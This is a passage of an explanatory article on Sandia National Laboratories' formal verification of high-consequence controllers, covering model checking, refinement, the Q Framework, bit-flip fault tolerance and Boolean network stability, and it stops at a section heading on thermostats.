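# Formal verification of high-consequence software at Sandia National Laboratories, and its extension to neural networks

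## Why Sandia proves its controllers correct

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that software or hardware has a stated property, such as never entering a forbidden state. It is a branch of formal methods, which are techniques that either prove a design has a property or find a case in which it doesn't. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research and engineering center, uses these techniques on high-consequence systems, those whose failure could cause catastrophic harm. The main examples are the small digital controllers in nuclear weapons.

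A Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the arm of the Department of Energy responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. Sandia's headquarters are in Albuquerque, New Mexico, and the verification team works at a second site in Livermore, California. According to *Sandia Overview 2025* (2026), the labs had about 16,300 staff and operating costs of $5.6 billion in fiscal 2025. Sandia attributed 64.8 percent of that year's funding, about $3.74 billion, to nuclear deterrence.

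Sandia designs the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons. These include radar, safety systems, neutron generators, and the arming, fuzing and firing systems, according to Armstrong's slide deck from the Livermore site, *Formal Methods in PSAAP IV*. A digital controller in these parts reads signals, tracks its progress through a sequence of steps, and issues a command when the conditions for it hold. Armstrong likened most of Sandia's controllers to the one in a dishwasher. A typical processor, which Sandia designs and makes itself, runs at 5 to 10 megahertz, about the speed of a 1980s home computer, with megabytes of memory and roughly 100 kilobytes of storage for start-up code.

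*Formal Verification of High-Consequence Controls*, a 2016 poster by Armstrong, Hulette and colleagues, described Sandia's requirements as stricter than is typical elsewhere and its devices as simpler in many cases. Pollard (2024), in *Verification of Digital Numerics for High Consequence Systems*, added that an error would have very serious consequences and concluded that the controllers were a good use case for formal methods. The devices' simplicity makes a complete proof feasible, and the consequences of an error justify the labor it takes.

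### What testing cannot establish

The central requirement for such a controller, called an always/never requirement, is that it always act when properly commanded and never act otherwise. A dishwasher, for example, should always start when someone shuts the door and presses the button, and should never spray water while the door is open. A tester can partly confirm the first half by shutting the door and pressing the button a few hundred times. But tests give evidence only about the sequences of events they try, and the second half covers every sequence the machine could encounter, including a power cut in mid-cycle, a latch that bounces while a child leans on the button, and combinations nobody has thought of.

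Morris Wright, Armstrong and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods*, accepted testing and simulation as sufficient for questions such as aerodynamics or heat transfer, but held that no testing can guarantee that a digital system meets an always/never requirement. The difference is largely that physical behavior tends to change smoothly. A casing that survives 80 degrees and 100 degrees will very probably survive 90, so a few measurements cover the range between them. Tests of digital logic don't cover the untested cases in this way, because one changed bit can send a program down an entirely different path.

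Even a single arithmetic operation such as division can't be tested in full, because trying every pair of double-precision numbers would take 2¹²⁸ divisions. *Survey of Existing Tools for Formal Verification* (Armstrong, Punnoose and colleagues, 2014) cites the division flaw in Intel's Pentium processor, a rare error that extensive testing missed and users found a year after release. A controller is harder to test than a divider because its behavior also depends on earlier events, so a tester would have to vary the order and timing of the inputs as well as their values.

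A hypothetical controller with 64 bits of state, the memory that eight typed characters occupy, has 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible states. A test rig that checked a million states per second would need about 585,000 years to check each one once. Many of the states may be unreachable, and skipping them would shorten the job, but identifying them requires analyzing the design. Checking each state once also would not cover every input the controller might receive in that state.

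A proof can cover many states at once, so nobody has to check them one by one. Suppose the dishwasher's program sets the pump to "on" or "off" at every tick of its clock, and sets it to "on" only if the door sensor reads "shut". Then the pump is off at every tick when the sensor reads "open", whatever the rest of the memory holds.

The argument concerns the sensor's reading, so it fails if the sensor is stuck. It also covers only the property that someone stated. *The Q Compiler for Verifying High-Consequence Controls* (Aytac, 2018) gives an example from Wi-Fi. In 2005 researchers published a proof of correctness for a Wi-Fi security protocol, and in 2017 two others published an attack on the protocol that violated none of the proved properties. The properties that mattered concerned the order of events in time, which the protocol's specification had no way to express.

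### The basic ideas

A state machine describes a device as a set of conditions it can be in, with rules for moving between them. In their 2014 survey, Armstrong and colleagues used the example of a thermostat whose heater is off, on low or on high. The heater goes from low to high if the room is still too cold after 20 ticks of the clock. A statechart is a diagram of a state machine in which states can contain other states or run side by side. "Low" and "high" can sit inside a larger state, "heating", so that one arrow from "heating" to "off" handles an emergency in either state. Sandia chose this notation because its designers, as Aytac noted, already drew similar diagrams in their specifications.

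Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what holds over time. It adds operators to ordinary logic, including G, "at every moment from now on", and F, "now or at some later moment". At a crossroads, G ¬(north green ∧ east green) means that the two roads never have a green light at the same time, and G (car waiting → F green) means that every waiting car eventually gets a green light. The first is a safety property and the second is a liveness property, and they correspond to the "never" and the "always" in Sandia's requirements.

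Model checking automatically searches all reachable states of a model for a violation of a property. The search can end with a pass, a counterexample (the steps that lead to the violation), or no answer because there are too many states. Armstrong and colleagues illustrated a limitation of the method with a counter that runs from 0 to 1,000,000. Any reader can see that the counter will reach 999,999, but NuSMV, a widely used open-source model checker, has to step through all the earlier numbers to establish this.

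Induction makes it possible to prove a claim about every case without checking each one, just as we know a whole row of dominoes will fall if the first one falls and each knocks over the next. In a proof assistant, a person builds inductive arguments and the program checks every step. Proof assistants can handle systems that model checkers can't, but they require more expertise. Some also produce a record of the proof that separate software can check, whereas a model checker usually outputs only "pass", so its user has to trust the tool.

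Refinement means proving that a detailed design does only what a more abstract design allows. The first design of the thermostat might have two states, "off" and "heating", and a later one might split "heating" into "low" and "high". Suppose we count both "low" and "high" as "heating". If the first design allows every sequence of states the later one can go through, then whatever the first design never does, the later one never does either.

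Refinement tools break the work into proof obligations, which are individual statements that a person or a program must prove. The 2014 survey illustrates a failed obligation with a flawed home alarm. One requirement is that the siren sounds only while the alarm is armed. The event that starts the siren checks that a sensor has tripped and that a delay has run out, but not that the alarm is still armed, so a householder who disarms it during the delay may hear the siren anyway. The matching obligation is that if the requirement holds before this event, it also holds afterward. This cannot be proved, and the failed attempt leads the designer to the missing check.

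Refinement in Event-B, the notation used in the alarm example, preserves safety properties but not liveness properties. Armstrong and colleagues warned that a design that does nothing therefore counts as a valid refinement. A thermostat stuck on "off", for example, violates no "never" requirement. This kind of refinement can show that the finished device meets the "never" half of a requirement, but the "always" half needs other evidence, such as testing.

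A neural network is a program whose behavior comes from numbers adjusted during training on examples. A network trained on many photographs labeled "cat" or "dog" can sort new photographs, though nobody wrote a rule for telling the animals apart. Because there is no written rule to check, a proof about the network has to start from the trained numbers.

### The program since 2011

The Livermore group's early talks covered both formal methods and the study of complex systems. Sandia National Laboratories' *Complex System Modeling and Science-Based Cybersecurity* (2011) started from a classic result of computer science, that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given flaw. The presenters proposed formal methods for designs small enough to analyze exhaustively and, for the rest, structures that tolerate undiscovered faults. They compared two circuits that both correctly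 add a pair of one-bit numbers. When each gate erred 1 percent of the time, one circuit averaged 0.10 wrong output bits and the other 0.73. The presenters attributed this gap to the average number of inputs per gate.

A second Sandia talk, *Leveraging Formal Methods and Confronting Complexity for Digital System Reliability and Security* (2011), described the labs' systems as highly complex compared with most industrial applications. That description is hard to reconcile with the later comparison to a dishwasher. Morris Wright and colleagues came closest to doing so in 2023, when they called the controllers fairly small by industrial standards but large when measured by their requirements. The 2011 presenters also conceded that their verification covered only circuits that behave digitally and receive inputs in the expected range, which left out radiation and accidents.

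*Leveraging Formal Methods and Fuzzing to Verify Security and Reliability Properties* (Ruthruff, Armstrong and colleagues, 2012) reports a one-year project that compared model checking with random testing. The first problem was to recognize one secret string of bits and reject all others, as a password check does. A stronglink, a mechanical safety device in a weapon, does a similar job. It works like a combination lock and jams at the first wrong step. The team used an evolutionary algorithm to generate more than 7,000 circuits for strings of up to 64 bits, some perfect and some that accepted a few wrong strings. The model checker NuSMV classified every circuit correctly and, for each faulty one, produced a string that the circuit wrongly accepted. The team then ran 1,000 random tests on each faulty 32-bit circuit and found none of the flaws.

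That result is less surprising than it sounds. There are 4.3 billion strings of 32 bits, so 1,000 tests cover only about one in 4 million. A flaw affecting even 1 percent of inputs would almost certainly have shown up, so these flaws were far rarer. Purely random testing is also a weak method to compare against, since a good tester would try strings close to the right one.

The second experiment is the more persuasive, because a flaw in a real Sandia application inspired it. Two intrusion sensors share one counter. To record an intrusion, a sensor reads the counter, adds one and writes the result back, and trouble starts when the other sensor acts between the reading and the writing. With ten intrusions at each sensor the count should be 20. It can end at 2:

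1. Sensor A reads 0 and pauses.
2. Sensor B records nine intrusions, and the counter stands at 9.
3. Sensor A writes 1, wiping out B's work.
4. Sensor B reads 1 for its last intrusion and pauses.
5. Sensor A records its nine remaining intrusions, and the counter stands at 10.
6. Sensor B writes 2.

SPIN, a model checker that Bell Labs first built for telephone switches, found the worst case within a few minutes on one processor of a desktop machine. Ten million random simulations took about an hour on the same machine and never produced a count below 9.

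The fuzzing in the title was the least developed part of the work. Fuzzing means running a program on masses of generated inputs to see what breaks, and the team proposed using proofs to narrow the search. If a model checker proves that a circuit requires the right value for 10 of 64 bits, the fuzzer does not need to vary those bits, which shrinks its search space by a factor of 2¹⁰, about 1,000. Ruthruff and colleagues gave this calculation but reported no trial. They also acknowledged that model checking commonly could not handle realistic systems, and they saw more promise in verifying components separately and combining the results. Some of the team meanwhile analyzed a weapon subsystem still in design and said this led to key improvements, but they gave no details. Armstrong later said the approach had already prevented defects, also without giving an example.

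By 2014 Sandia was deciding which tools to use. Armstrong and colleagues judged Frama-C, a set of tools for analyzing C programs, a reasonable choice for C, and found that commercial hardware checkers could cost as much as $400,000 a year. Rodin, the tool set for Event-B, came closest to their goal of designs that are correct by construction, but it lacked a notion of time and a way to nest one part of a model inside another. Sandia later built its own statechart language and a compiler, Q, that translates statecharts into the input languages of existing tools. *Demonstration of Model-Based Design for Digital Controller Using Formal Methods*, by Mayo, Morris Wright and colleagues, describes a workflow from fiscal 2019 that exhaustively analyzes both state machines and C code.

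The group is now Sandia's Digital Foundations & Mathematics department. According to its web page, *Digital Foundations & Mathematics*, as of April 2025 the staff also modeled electronics for extreme environments and designed fault-tolerant computing hardware, besides verifying software. The publications listed there run to 2024 and include a formalization in the Coq proof assistant of the core of Why3, a program-verification tool. Pollard also wrote a May 2025 workshop paper with Max Fan and Ariel Kellison on a machine-checked treatment of numerical error.

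In April 2026 the department was hiring a formal verification researcher in Livermore for up to $280,600 a year (Sandia National Laboratories, *Senior/Principal R&D Cybersecurity*, 2026). The duties include evaluating AI for drafting formal models and specifications from written documents, provided it does not lower the level of assurance. Sandia and Idaho National Laboratory also scheduled a workshop for September 15–17, 2026, on applying formal methods to systems that contain AI (GovEvents, *Sandia National Laboratories*).

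## From a state-machine specification to proven C code

Sandia's main published method for verifying controller software is the Q Framework, a set of tools that includes the Q compiler. A team of about ten people uses it with the designers and programmers of several embedded systems, as Pollard, Armstrong and colleagues reported in *Q* (2022). A model checker proves that a state-machine model of the controller meets its requirements, and a second tool proves that the C code is a refinement of that model. Many industrial users of model checking stop after the first step, without checking that the programmers followed the model.

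### From English to two sets of proofs

The work starts from informal diagrams and requirements written in Microsoft Word. An analyst redraws the design as a statechart in Stateflow, a commercial tool that can also simulate the chart, and writes the requirements by hand as temporal logic formulas. No software can prove this step correct, because the English requirements have no exact meaning to compare the formulas with.

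Stateflow has no formally defined meaning either, so Armstrong and Hulette (2019), in *A Domain-Specific Language for High-Consequence Control Software*, restricted its rules to a version they could define exactly. For example, an arrow may go up or down only one level of nesting.

QSpeckler translates the chart and the formulas into QSpec, Sandia's own text format for statecharts. The QLang compiler then turns the QSpec file into a model that NuSMV can search for violations of the formulas, and a set of contracts for the C code, which are conditions that must hold before and after each function runs. QLang also generates proof obligations that the file is consistent and that the two outputs agree. If the provers can't prove them, QLang produces no output.

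Another tool, QFact, attaches the contracts to the C code. The C standard leaves many details open, so the code first needs some cleaning up. In sum(foo(), bar()), for example, a compiler may call either function first, so if each function prints its own name, programs from two correct compilers can print different output. The team settles the order by converting the code into Clight, a simpler form of C with an exact definition, and back again. Frama-C then generates proof obligations from the code and its contracts and passes them to automatic provers. Finally, scripts write the status of each requirement back into the original Word document, where the designers can see it.

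If NuSMV finds a counterexample, QSpeckler turns it into a Stateflow test case. The designers can replay it in the tool they already use and decide whether the design or the formula is wrong. In *Synthesis of Correct Digital Controller Models from Specifications by Model Transformation*, Smith explored generating a correct model from the specification instead of checking one afterward.

### The coffee maker

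Pollard and colleagues illustrated the framework with a coffee maker that has three states, Ready, Confirm and Brewing. It starts in Ready. A variable called brew counts the ticks of brewing time, and a second state machine plays a customer who keeps paying and confirming. The slides by Pollard and colleagues give every transition:

| From | To | Condition | Effect on brew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | Confirm | coin inserted | none |
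| Confirm | Brewing | confirmed | set to 0 |
| Confirm | Ready | canceled | none |
| Brewing | Brewing | brew < 2 | add 1 |
| Brewing | Confirm | canceled and brew < 2 | none |
| Brewing | Ready | brew = 2 | set to 0 |

The machine dispenses coffee on the last of these transitions. The safety requirement is that it never goes back to Confirm once the coffee is done. The formula for this is AG ¬(state = Confirm ∧ brew = 2), where A means "on all paths" and G means "at every moment".

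The published diagram gives no starting value for brew, so suppose it is 0. We can then prove the requirement by induction, using a slightly stronger claim: brew is at most 1 in Ready and Confirm, and at most 2 in Brewing. This is true at the start, and each transition keeps it true:

1. Moving between Ready and Confirm leaves brew alone, so it stays at most 1.
2. Going from Confirm to Brewing sets brew to 0.
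3. Another tick of brewing requires brew to be below 2, so adding 1 gives at most 2.
4. Canceling during brewing also requires brew to be below 2, so the machine arrives in Confirm with at most 1.
5. Finishing the coffee sets brew to 0.

The machine therefore never reaches Confirm with brew = 2. The proof has to mention Ready, even though the requirement doesn't, because a coin takes the machine from Ready to Confirm without changing brew. If brew started at 2, the first coin would violate the requirement. Nobody has to think of the stronger claim when using NuSMV, because it can search the only seven reachable combinations of state and brew.

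If the designer had forgotten the condition "brew < 2" on canceling, a customer could insert a coin, confirm, wait two ticks and cancel, leaving the machine in Confirm with a finished coffee. NuSMV would report a sequence like this one, and the designers would use it as a test case.

### A formula that misses its requirement

The second requirement is that the machine eventually dispenses coffee after someone inserts a coin. Pollard and colleagues wrote this as coin → EF (state = Ready). E means "on some path", so the right-hand side is true whenever the machine is in Ready or could reach it later.

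That is much weaker than the English. The machine may never take the path that leads to Ready, and it can also reach Ready because the customer canceled, in which case there is no coffee. NuSMV also evaluates the formula in the starting state, which is Ready, so the formula is true before anything happens and would be true of a coffee maker that couldn't brew. An earlier draft by Pollard and colleagues had an example without this problem. The English there required only that the machine be able to reach Confirm, which is what EF (state = Confirm) means.

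A closer translation would be AG (coin → AF dispensed), meaning that on every path, a coin eventually leads to coffee. The machine in the table does not satisfy this formula because customers can cancel, so the English sentence is missing an exception for cancellation.

An analyst can catch an empty formula by breaking the design on purpose and seeing whether the check fails. If we deleted the coffee maker's transition from Brewing to Ready, the EF formula would still pass, and the analyst would know that something was wrong with the formula. In the workflow from fiscal 2019, Mayo and colleagues included some example models and code that violated the stated properties, and verification failed as expected. These examples show that the tools can detect violations, but not how the workflow handles a full-size controller.

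### Connecting the model to the code

To prove that C code refines the model, the analyst first supplies a map from model states to conditions on the program's variables. Suppose a program for the coffee maker stores its state in the variable `mode` (0 for Ready, 1 for Confirm, 2 for Brewing) and the brewing time in `ticks`. The map would match "Brewing with brew = 1" to "`mode` = 2 and `ticks` = 1".

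QLang uses the map to turn each transition into a contract of the form {p} f {q}, which means that if p is true before function f runs, and f finishes, q is true afterward. For a tick of brewing, p could be "mode = 2, ticks = 1 and the customer has confirmed", and q could be "mode = 2 and ticks = 2". Frama-C works backward from q. If the function adds 1 to ticks, then ticks can be 2 afterward only if it was 1 before, which p guarantees. Further conditions limit what else the function may change and require that the listed cases be the only ones.

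The contracts cover only the moments before and after a function runs. When the coffee is done, the program might set mode to 0 and then set ticks to 0. Between these two instructions, mode is 0 and ticks is 2, which matches no state the model can reach. Pollard and colleagues treat such intermediate steps as silent, meaning nothing outside the program can observe them. They prove a property called weak simulation. Suppose the map relates program state p to model state q, and the program moves from p to p′ with an observable action a. The model must then be able to get from q to some q′ with the same action a, plus any number of silent steps, and the map must relate p′ to q′. Applying this to each step in turn shows that the model allows every sequence of observable actions the program can produce.

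Inputs from hardware complicate this. C programmers mark a variable, such as a register connected to the coin slot, as volatile if something outside the program can change it at any time. A function might read a 1 from the register and accept the coin, but the register might be back at 0 by the time the function returns. Someone who looked only at the final values would conclude that the machine had accepted a coin that wasn't there. Pollard and colleagues therefore add ghost variables, which exist only in the proof. One counts the readings, and each reading gets a permanent entry in a numbered list. The contract can then refer to "reading number 7, which was 1" even after the register changes.

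Safety properties carry over from the model to the code because any violation is a finite sequence of actions that ends in something bad. If the code could produce that sequence, the model could too, and NuSMV would have found it.

A liveness property, by contrast, is violated when something never happens. A function stuck in an endless loop satisfies all its contracts, since they apply only to functions that finish. The models also allow any number of consecutive "stuttering" steps, in which one component does nothing while another with a faster clock moves ahead. A component that stuttered forever would pass every safety check, like the thermostat stuck on "off".

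A fairness assumption rules this out. *Formal verification and validation of run-to-completion style state charts using Event-B* (Morris, Snook and colleagues, 2022) defines two kinds. Under weak fairness, an event that stays possible from some point on must happen infinitely often (FG possible → GF happens). Strong fairness requires the same of an event that is possible infinitely often, even with interruptions (GF possible → GF happens). With weak fairness, a customer who stays at the counter eventually gets served, and with strong fairness so does one who keeps leaving and returning. Pollard and colleagues left fairness to future work, so in 2022 the framework could prove liveness for a model but not for the C code.

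### State explosion and other limits

QLang removes all nesting and parallelism from a statechart before translating it. This "flattening" keeps the compiler simple, which makes its output easier to trust, but it multiplies the number of states. Five parallel machines with ten states each become one machine with 100,000 (10⁵) states. According to Pollard and colleagues, this growth is often a practical problem with more than two or three parallel states, and the files for NuSMV can run to many gigabytes. Having NuSMV combine the machines itself sometimes helps.

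Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids building the combined machine. An analyst might prove that the brewer works correctly assuming the payment system never sends two coin signals in a row, and then prove separately that the payment system never does. Five ten-state machines would then need five small searches instead of one large one, though someone has to find assumptions that are true and strong enough. Sandia's analysts have done this by hand for large models. They were also investigating a circular version, in which each component's proof relies on the other's guarantee. This is valid if each guarantee depends only on what the other component did at earlier ticks.

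The C code must also follow strict rules. Each function may perform at most one externally visible action, and all hardware access must be in separate functions. Sandia can impose these rules because its analysts work closely with the programmers, but older code might need to be rewritten. The team hoped to relax the rules by generating more of the contracts automatically.

Frama-C assumes that the contracts for the hardware functions are true. If a contract specifies that writing a 1 to a register turns the pump off, but on the real board it turns the pump on, the proof will succeed and the machine will still spray water. Pollard and colleagues acknowledged that errors could enter this way and planned to extend the framework to hardware.

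### Adding detail in stages

Sandia staff and researchers at the University of Southampton tried to keep proofs manageable by starting from a very simple model. Morris and colleagues translated statecharts into Event-B, using a drone as their example. The first model of the drone has little more than the states off, starting and operational. Four refinements then add flying and landing, a battery monitor, the details of takeoff, and a way to cancel takeoff. In a refinement, designers may tighten the condition on a transition, add actions that affect only new variables, or put a statechart inside a state. They may not add behavior that the simpler model rules out, so the path from takeoff to an emergency descent had to be included in the first refinement. An earlier published version of the drone added that path in a later refinement, under a looser definition of refinement that doesn't preserve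 safety properties.

One requirement was that the battery have more than 20 percent charge whenever the drone is in the state "battery OK". This isn't literally true, because the controller needs a moment to leave that state after the charge drops to 20 percent. Morris and colleagues instead proved that either the charge is above 20 percent or the controller hasn't finished reacting. The provers handled every proof obligation in the example automatically. The team also outlined a proof that the controller always finishes reacting, a liveness property. These results are about statecharts, so any C code would need its own proof.

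Sandia also wrote a model checker, MC3, and described it in *Applying Incremental, Inductive Model Checking to the Modal Mu Calculus* (2021). Its method resembles the coffee-maker proof. MC3 uses a Boolean logic solver to build, piece by piece, a claim that every transition preserves. Earlier methods of this kind could handle some temporal logics, and MC3 extends them to a more expressive logic that includes all of those. The public code, *MC3*, is a version 0.1.0 prototype, but by 2023 Morris Wright and colleagues were using MC3 alongside NuSMV to prove that the specification of a single device refines the specification of the whole system.

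### Below the C code

For some firmware, Sandia uses the proof assistant Coq instead of a model checker. Analysts write a detailed specification in Coq and prove that it meets the requirements. They then prove that the C code matches the specification, using the Verified Software Toolchain, a set of rules for reasoning about C inside Coq. The rules themselves have been proved in Coq. Pollard and colleagues wrote that this approach gives the strongest assurance but takes a lot of time. Machine learning that finds and repairs proofs could reduce the labor, and Armstrong listed it among the group's research interests.

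A compiler must still turn the C code into machine instructions. Sandia uses CompCert, whose developers proved in Coq that the instructions preserve the behavior of the C program. *Dishwashers of Armageddon* (Armstrong, Evans and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2011 study in which random testing found hundreds of errors in mainstream C compilers and none in CompCert's core. The Verified Software Toolchain uses the same definition of C as CompCert, so its proofs about the C code carry over to the compiled instructions.

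The group's goal is "One Q.E.D.", a single proof that runs from the specification through the C code and the machine instructions to the hardware. In 2023 the chain of proofs still had gaps. Morris Wright and colleagues called it unbroken that year because a proof connected each layer to the one above, but they also noted that nobody had verified the linker, the preprocessor or the standard C library, all of which help turn source code into a running program.

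The hardware part was less complete. Sandia was comparing its next-generation processor, and the bus that connects it to other circuits, with formal specifications across all possible behaviors. Much of the work was making those specifications complete and free of errors. For other circuits, the chain of refinements did not exist yet. Engineers translated the English specification by hand into assertions, which are statements about the circuit that a tool can check, and then used either model checking or random testing. Only model checking amounts to a proof. Aytac had said in 2018 that the Q compiler could target hardware through such assertions, so the hand translation suggests that this use of the compiler wasn't ready for these circuits.

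Software and hardware also differ in how their components' steps are timed, and Armstrong and Hulette worked out how one model can cover both. Let N₁ and N₂ stand for a real step by each of two machines, and S₁ and S₂ for a stutter. The loosest model allows (N₁ ∨ S₁) ∧ (N₂ ∨ S₂), so either machine or both may stutter. For two threads of a C program, they remove S₁ ∧ S₂, so at least one machine always moves. For clocked hardware, they keep only N₁ ∧ N₂, so a machine with nothing to do needs an explicit transition back to its current state. Each version refines the looser one, so a proof that something never happens in the loosest model also holds for the software and hardware versions.

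In December 2023, staff from the three US nuclear weapons laboratories and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory met to compare their work. *The First Tri-Lab Workshop on Formal Verification*, by Pollard, Aytac and colleagues, reports research gaps in embedded-system and hardware verification.

### Trusting the tools

A proof is only as reliable as the program that checks it. *Applying Formal Methods to Secure the Software Supply Chain* (Johnson-Freyd, Aytac and Hulette, 2021) advised the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on software that the US government buys. To make proof checking reliable, it recommended proof assistants in which a small program, the kernel, checks every proof. The kernel is small enough for people to inspect closely, and it rejects bad proofs, so the software that searches for proofs can be large and contain many errors. The paper also recommended compilers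 with their own correctness proofs, such as CompCert.

This leaves a problem that the computer scientist Ken Thompson made famous in a 1983 lecture. CompCert is itself a program that another compiler had to translate into machine instructions. If that compiler inserts a flaw, the proof about CompCert's source code won't reveal it. The proof assistant has the same weakness. Johnson-Freyd and colleagues suggested checking each proof with several independently written kernels, so that a flaw in one would be unlikely to affect the others.

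The Q Framework falls short of this standard. Its users have to trust NuSMV, Frama-C and the automatic provers, all of which are far larger than a kernel, as well as Sandia's translators. The team has defined the meaning of its statecharts in Coq, but Pollard and colleagues listed as an open question whether Q follows that definition. They accepted a lower degree of formal proof in exchange for automation and the ability to work with ordinary C. The department later formalized in Coq the core of Why3, which Frama-C uses to pass obligations to the provers. This is a step toward closing one of these gaps.

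## Damaged hardware and rounding error

The proofs described so far assume a machine that carries out every instruction exactly. But radiation can flip a bit in memory, a fire can destroy a sensor, and a processor rounds most of the fractions it computes. A proof that leaves out these effects is still valid, but it may not apply to the actual device.

### Proving safety for a damaged device

Out-of-nominal behavior is what a device does when it is damaged or outside its design conditions. A controller need not work properly after a fire, but it still must not act when it shouldn't. *Leveraging Abstraction to Establish Out-of-Nominal Safety Properties* (Mayo, Armstrong and Hulette, 2016) describes a method based on this distinction. Engineers first decide which safety requirements must hold even after damage. They then write an abstract model that allows both normal and faulty behavior, and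 prove that it meets those requirements. Any device that refines this model also meets them, whether or not it is damaged.

Their example was a turnstile with three variables, for the lock, the coin and the push. They wrote a normal model and a looser one in TLA+, a specification language. A model checker confirmed that each model met its own safety requirements and that the normal model refined the looser one.

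A simplified turnstile shows why this helps. It normally unlocks when someone inserts a coin and locks again when someone pushes through. Suppose the looser model lets an unlocked turnstile lock at any time or stay unlocked after a push, but still requires a coin to unlock it. If the push sensor breaks and gives random readings, the turnstile may lock out a paying customer or let a second person through. The looser model allows both, so the damaged turnstile still refines it and never unlocks without a coin. If the coin sensor breaks, however, a false reading can unlock the turnstile. The looser model doesn't allow this, so the proof does not cover that fault and the designers need another protection, such as a second sensor.

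Mayo (2017) pointed out in *Robust Digital Computation in the Physical World* that engineers may already have such a proof without realizing it. They often leave detail out of a model to make it easier to check, for example by letting a sensor reading take any value at any time. If the safety proof still succeeds, the safety property also holds when the real sensor fails and sends random values.

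The method assumes that the requirements for a damaged device are weaker than the normal ones, so a rule that applies only in an emergency, such as "lock permanently if the casing overheats", needs separate treatment. The method also covers only safety properties, so a turnstile that never opens again would pass.

### A lock that survives two flips

Suppose one bit controls a lock, with 0 for locked and 1 for unlocked. A single flip unlocks it. Now suppose the lock uses three bits, the locked code is 000, and only 111 unlocks it. One or two flips leave it locked, at a code such as 001 or 011. A model checker that allowed two flips would find no violation, but one that allowed three would find the sequence 000, 001, 011, 111.

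If each bit had a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping during an accident, independently of the others, the one-bit lock would open once in 1,000 accidents and the three-bit lock once in a billion. But a power surge that set every bit to 1 would open both. If 010 meant locked and 101 meant unlocked, opening the lock would still take three flips, and setting every bit to the same value wouldn't open it.

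Bit flips can also build up over time unless the controller keeps rewriting the locked code. And the circuit that compares the code with 111 may output its result on a single wire, where one fault could open the lock no matter how many bits the code has.

The extra bits also make the lock less likely to stay open, because flipping any one bit of 111 locks it. This is acceptable if the only requirement that must hold despite damage is that the lock never opens by mistake.

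### Finding the faults with Xyce

To use such a model, engineers need to know which faults can happen. Xyce, Sandia's circuit simulator, computes the voltages and currents in a circuit. Armstrong, Hulette and colleagues (2017), in *Tools for Simple Yet Very High Consequence Controls*, described how to turn its results into faults for a formal model:

1. Engineers build an electrical model of the part of the circuit that radiation or heat would affect, and treat the rest as ordinary 0s and 1s.
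2. They simulate the damage and record which bits come out wrong.
3. They add these errors to the formal model as events that can happen.
4. A formal tool checks whether the safety property still holds.

For the three-bit lock, a simulation might show that one particle can flip all three bits because they sit side by side on the chip. The designers could then move the bits apart and repeat the analysis.

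Like a test, the simulation covers only the conditions that someone chose to simulate. The proof covers everything the digital logic could do after the faults found in simulation, but not after a fault that the simulations missed. The 2017 talk and a 2016 poster by Armstrong and colleagues explain this workflow but give no results for an actual circuit.

### Do provable designs resist unexpected faults?

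Engineers can't list every possible fault. Mayo, Armstrong and Hulette (2015), in *Digital System Robustness via Design Constraints*, proposed that the constraints that make a design provable also make it resistant to unforeseen failures. They compared this robustness to that of living things, which survive many unexpected failures without having been verified.

Part of their evidence came from software. One project wrote a drone's control software in Ivory, a language that rules out certain memory errors, and the result was called "unhackable" after extensive attempts to break in. They also cited random tests that found no errors in the core of the CompCert compiler. According to a 2009 review by Woodcock and colleagues, developers who start with a formal model produce fewer faults even if they never verify anything afterward. Formally analyzing an existing design didn't seem to have this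 effect. Researchers had formally analyzed parts of LLVM, another compiler, but random testing suggested it was no more robust than its competitors.

This evidence fits the hypothesis but doesn't isolate the cause, because teams that choose formal methods may also be more careful or have more time. The examples also concern programming errors and attacks, but a program free of both can still fail when radiation flips a bit.

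### When a flip dies out

The same researchers studied hardware faults more directly with Boolean networks, which are idealized logic circuits. Each node is 0 or 1, and at every tick it takes a new value that depends on its inputs. The two adding circuits from the 2011 talk are Boolean networks. The more reliable one averaged 1.5 inputs per node, and the other averaged 2.5.

With random rules, an error tends to spread if nodes have more than two inputs on average and die out if they have fewer. When one input flips, a random rule changes its output half the time. If nodes have k inputs on average, each node also feeds k others on average, so one flip causes about k/2 flips at the next tick. After ten ticks, an average of 0.06 nodes are wrong for k = 1.5 (0.75¹⁰) and about 9 for k = 2.5 (1.25¹⁰).

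Mayo and colleagues used NuSMV to check how both adders responded to any single bit flip. The adder with 2.5 inputs per node could give a wrong answer after a flip at any of the 20 ticks. The other always recovered from a flip in the first 15 ticks but could give a wrong answer after one in the last five. In 2016, Mayo, Armstrong and Hulette found the same pattern in two versions of part of the turnstile's logic. One version withstood any single flip in the first 15 of its 20 layers, while a flip in the first layer could corrupt the other. Even the better circuits were vulnerable near the output, like the single wire in the lock.

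The k/2 estimate works for rules that produce 0 and 1 equally often, but many common rules don't. An AND gate produces 1 only if all its inputs are 1. *Characterizing short-term stability for Boolean networks over any distribution of transfer functions* (Seshadhri, Smith and colleagues, 2014) proves a formula for any mix of rules. The formula uses the influence I, which is the average number of a node's inputs that would change its output if flipped. The average number of wrong nodes after t ticks is I₀ × I₁ × … × Iₜ₋₁, the product of the influences at each tick. A flip dies out if the influence settles below 1 and spreads if it settles above 1.

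In a large network of two-input AND gates where half the nodes start at 1, flipping one input to a gate matters only if the other is 1, so the influence is twice the share of nodes at 1. That share falls from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/16, because a gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. The influence is therefore 1, then 1/2, then 1/8, and after three ticks one wrong node leaves an average of 1/16 of a wrong node. Under the k/2 estimate, the damage would have stayed the same size.

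Seshadhri and colleagues checked their predictions in simulations of 10,000 nodes. With rules modeled on gene regulation, the influence was about 0.3 and flips quickly died out, as the formula predicted.

The AND network is very stable, but it would be useless as a controller because nearly every node soon becomes 0. A turnstile's controller, for example, has to store the fact that a coin was inserted. Mayo and colleagues therefore recommended designs at or somewhat below the dividing line, where a circuit still responds to its inputs.

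The formula also assumes random wiring, whereas engineers wire a controller deliberately, and it describes only the first few ticks. A low average isn't enough to meet an always/never requirement, which allows no exceptions. The NuSMV checks cover every case in the model, but only for small example circuits and single flips. These results give designers reasons to prefer some circuits over others, but they would still have to verify the one they build.

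### A thermostat with a real temperature

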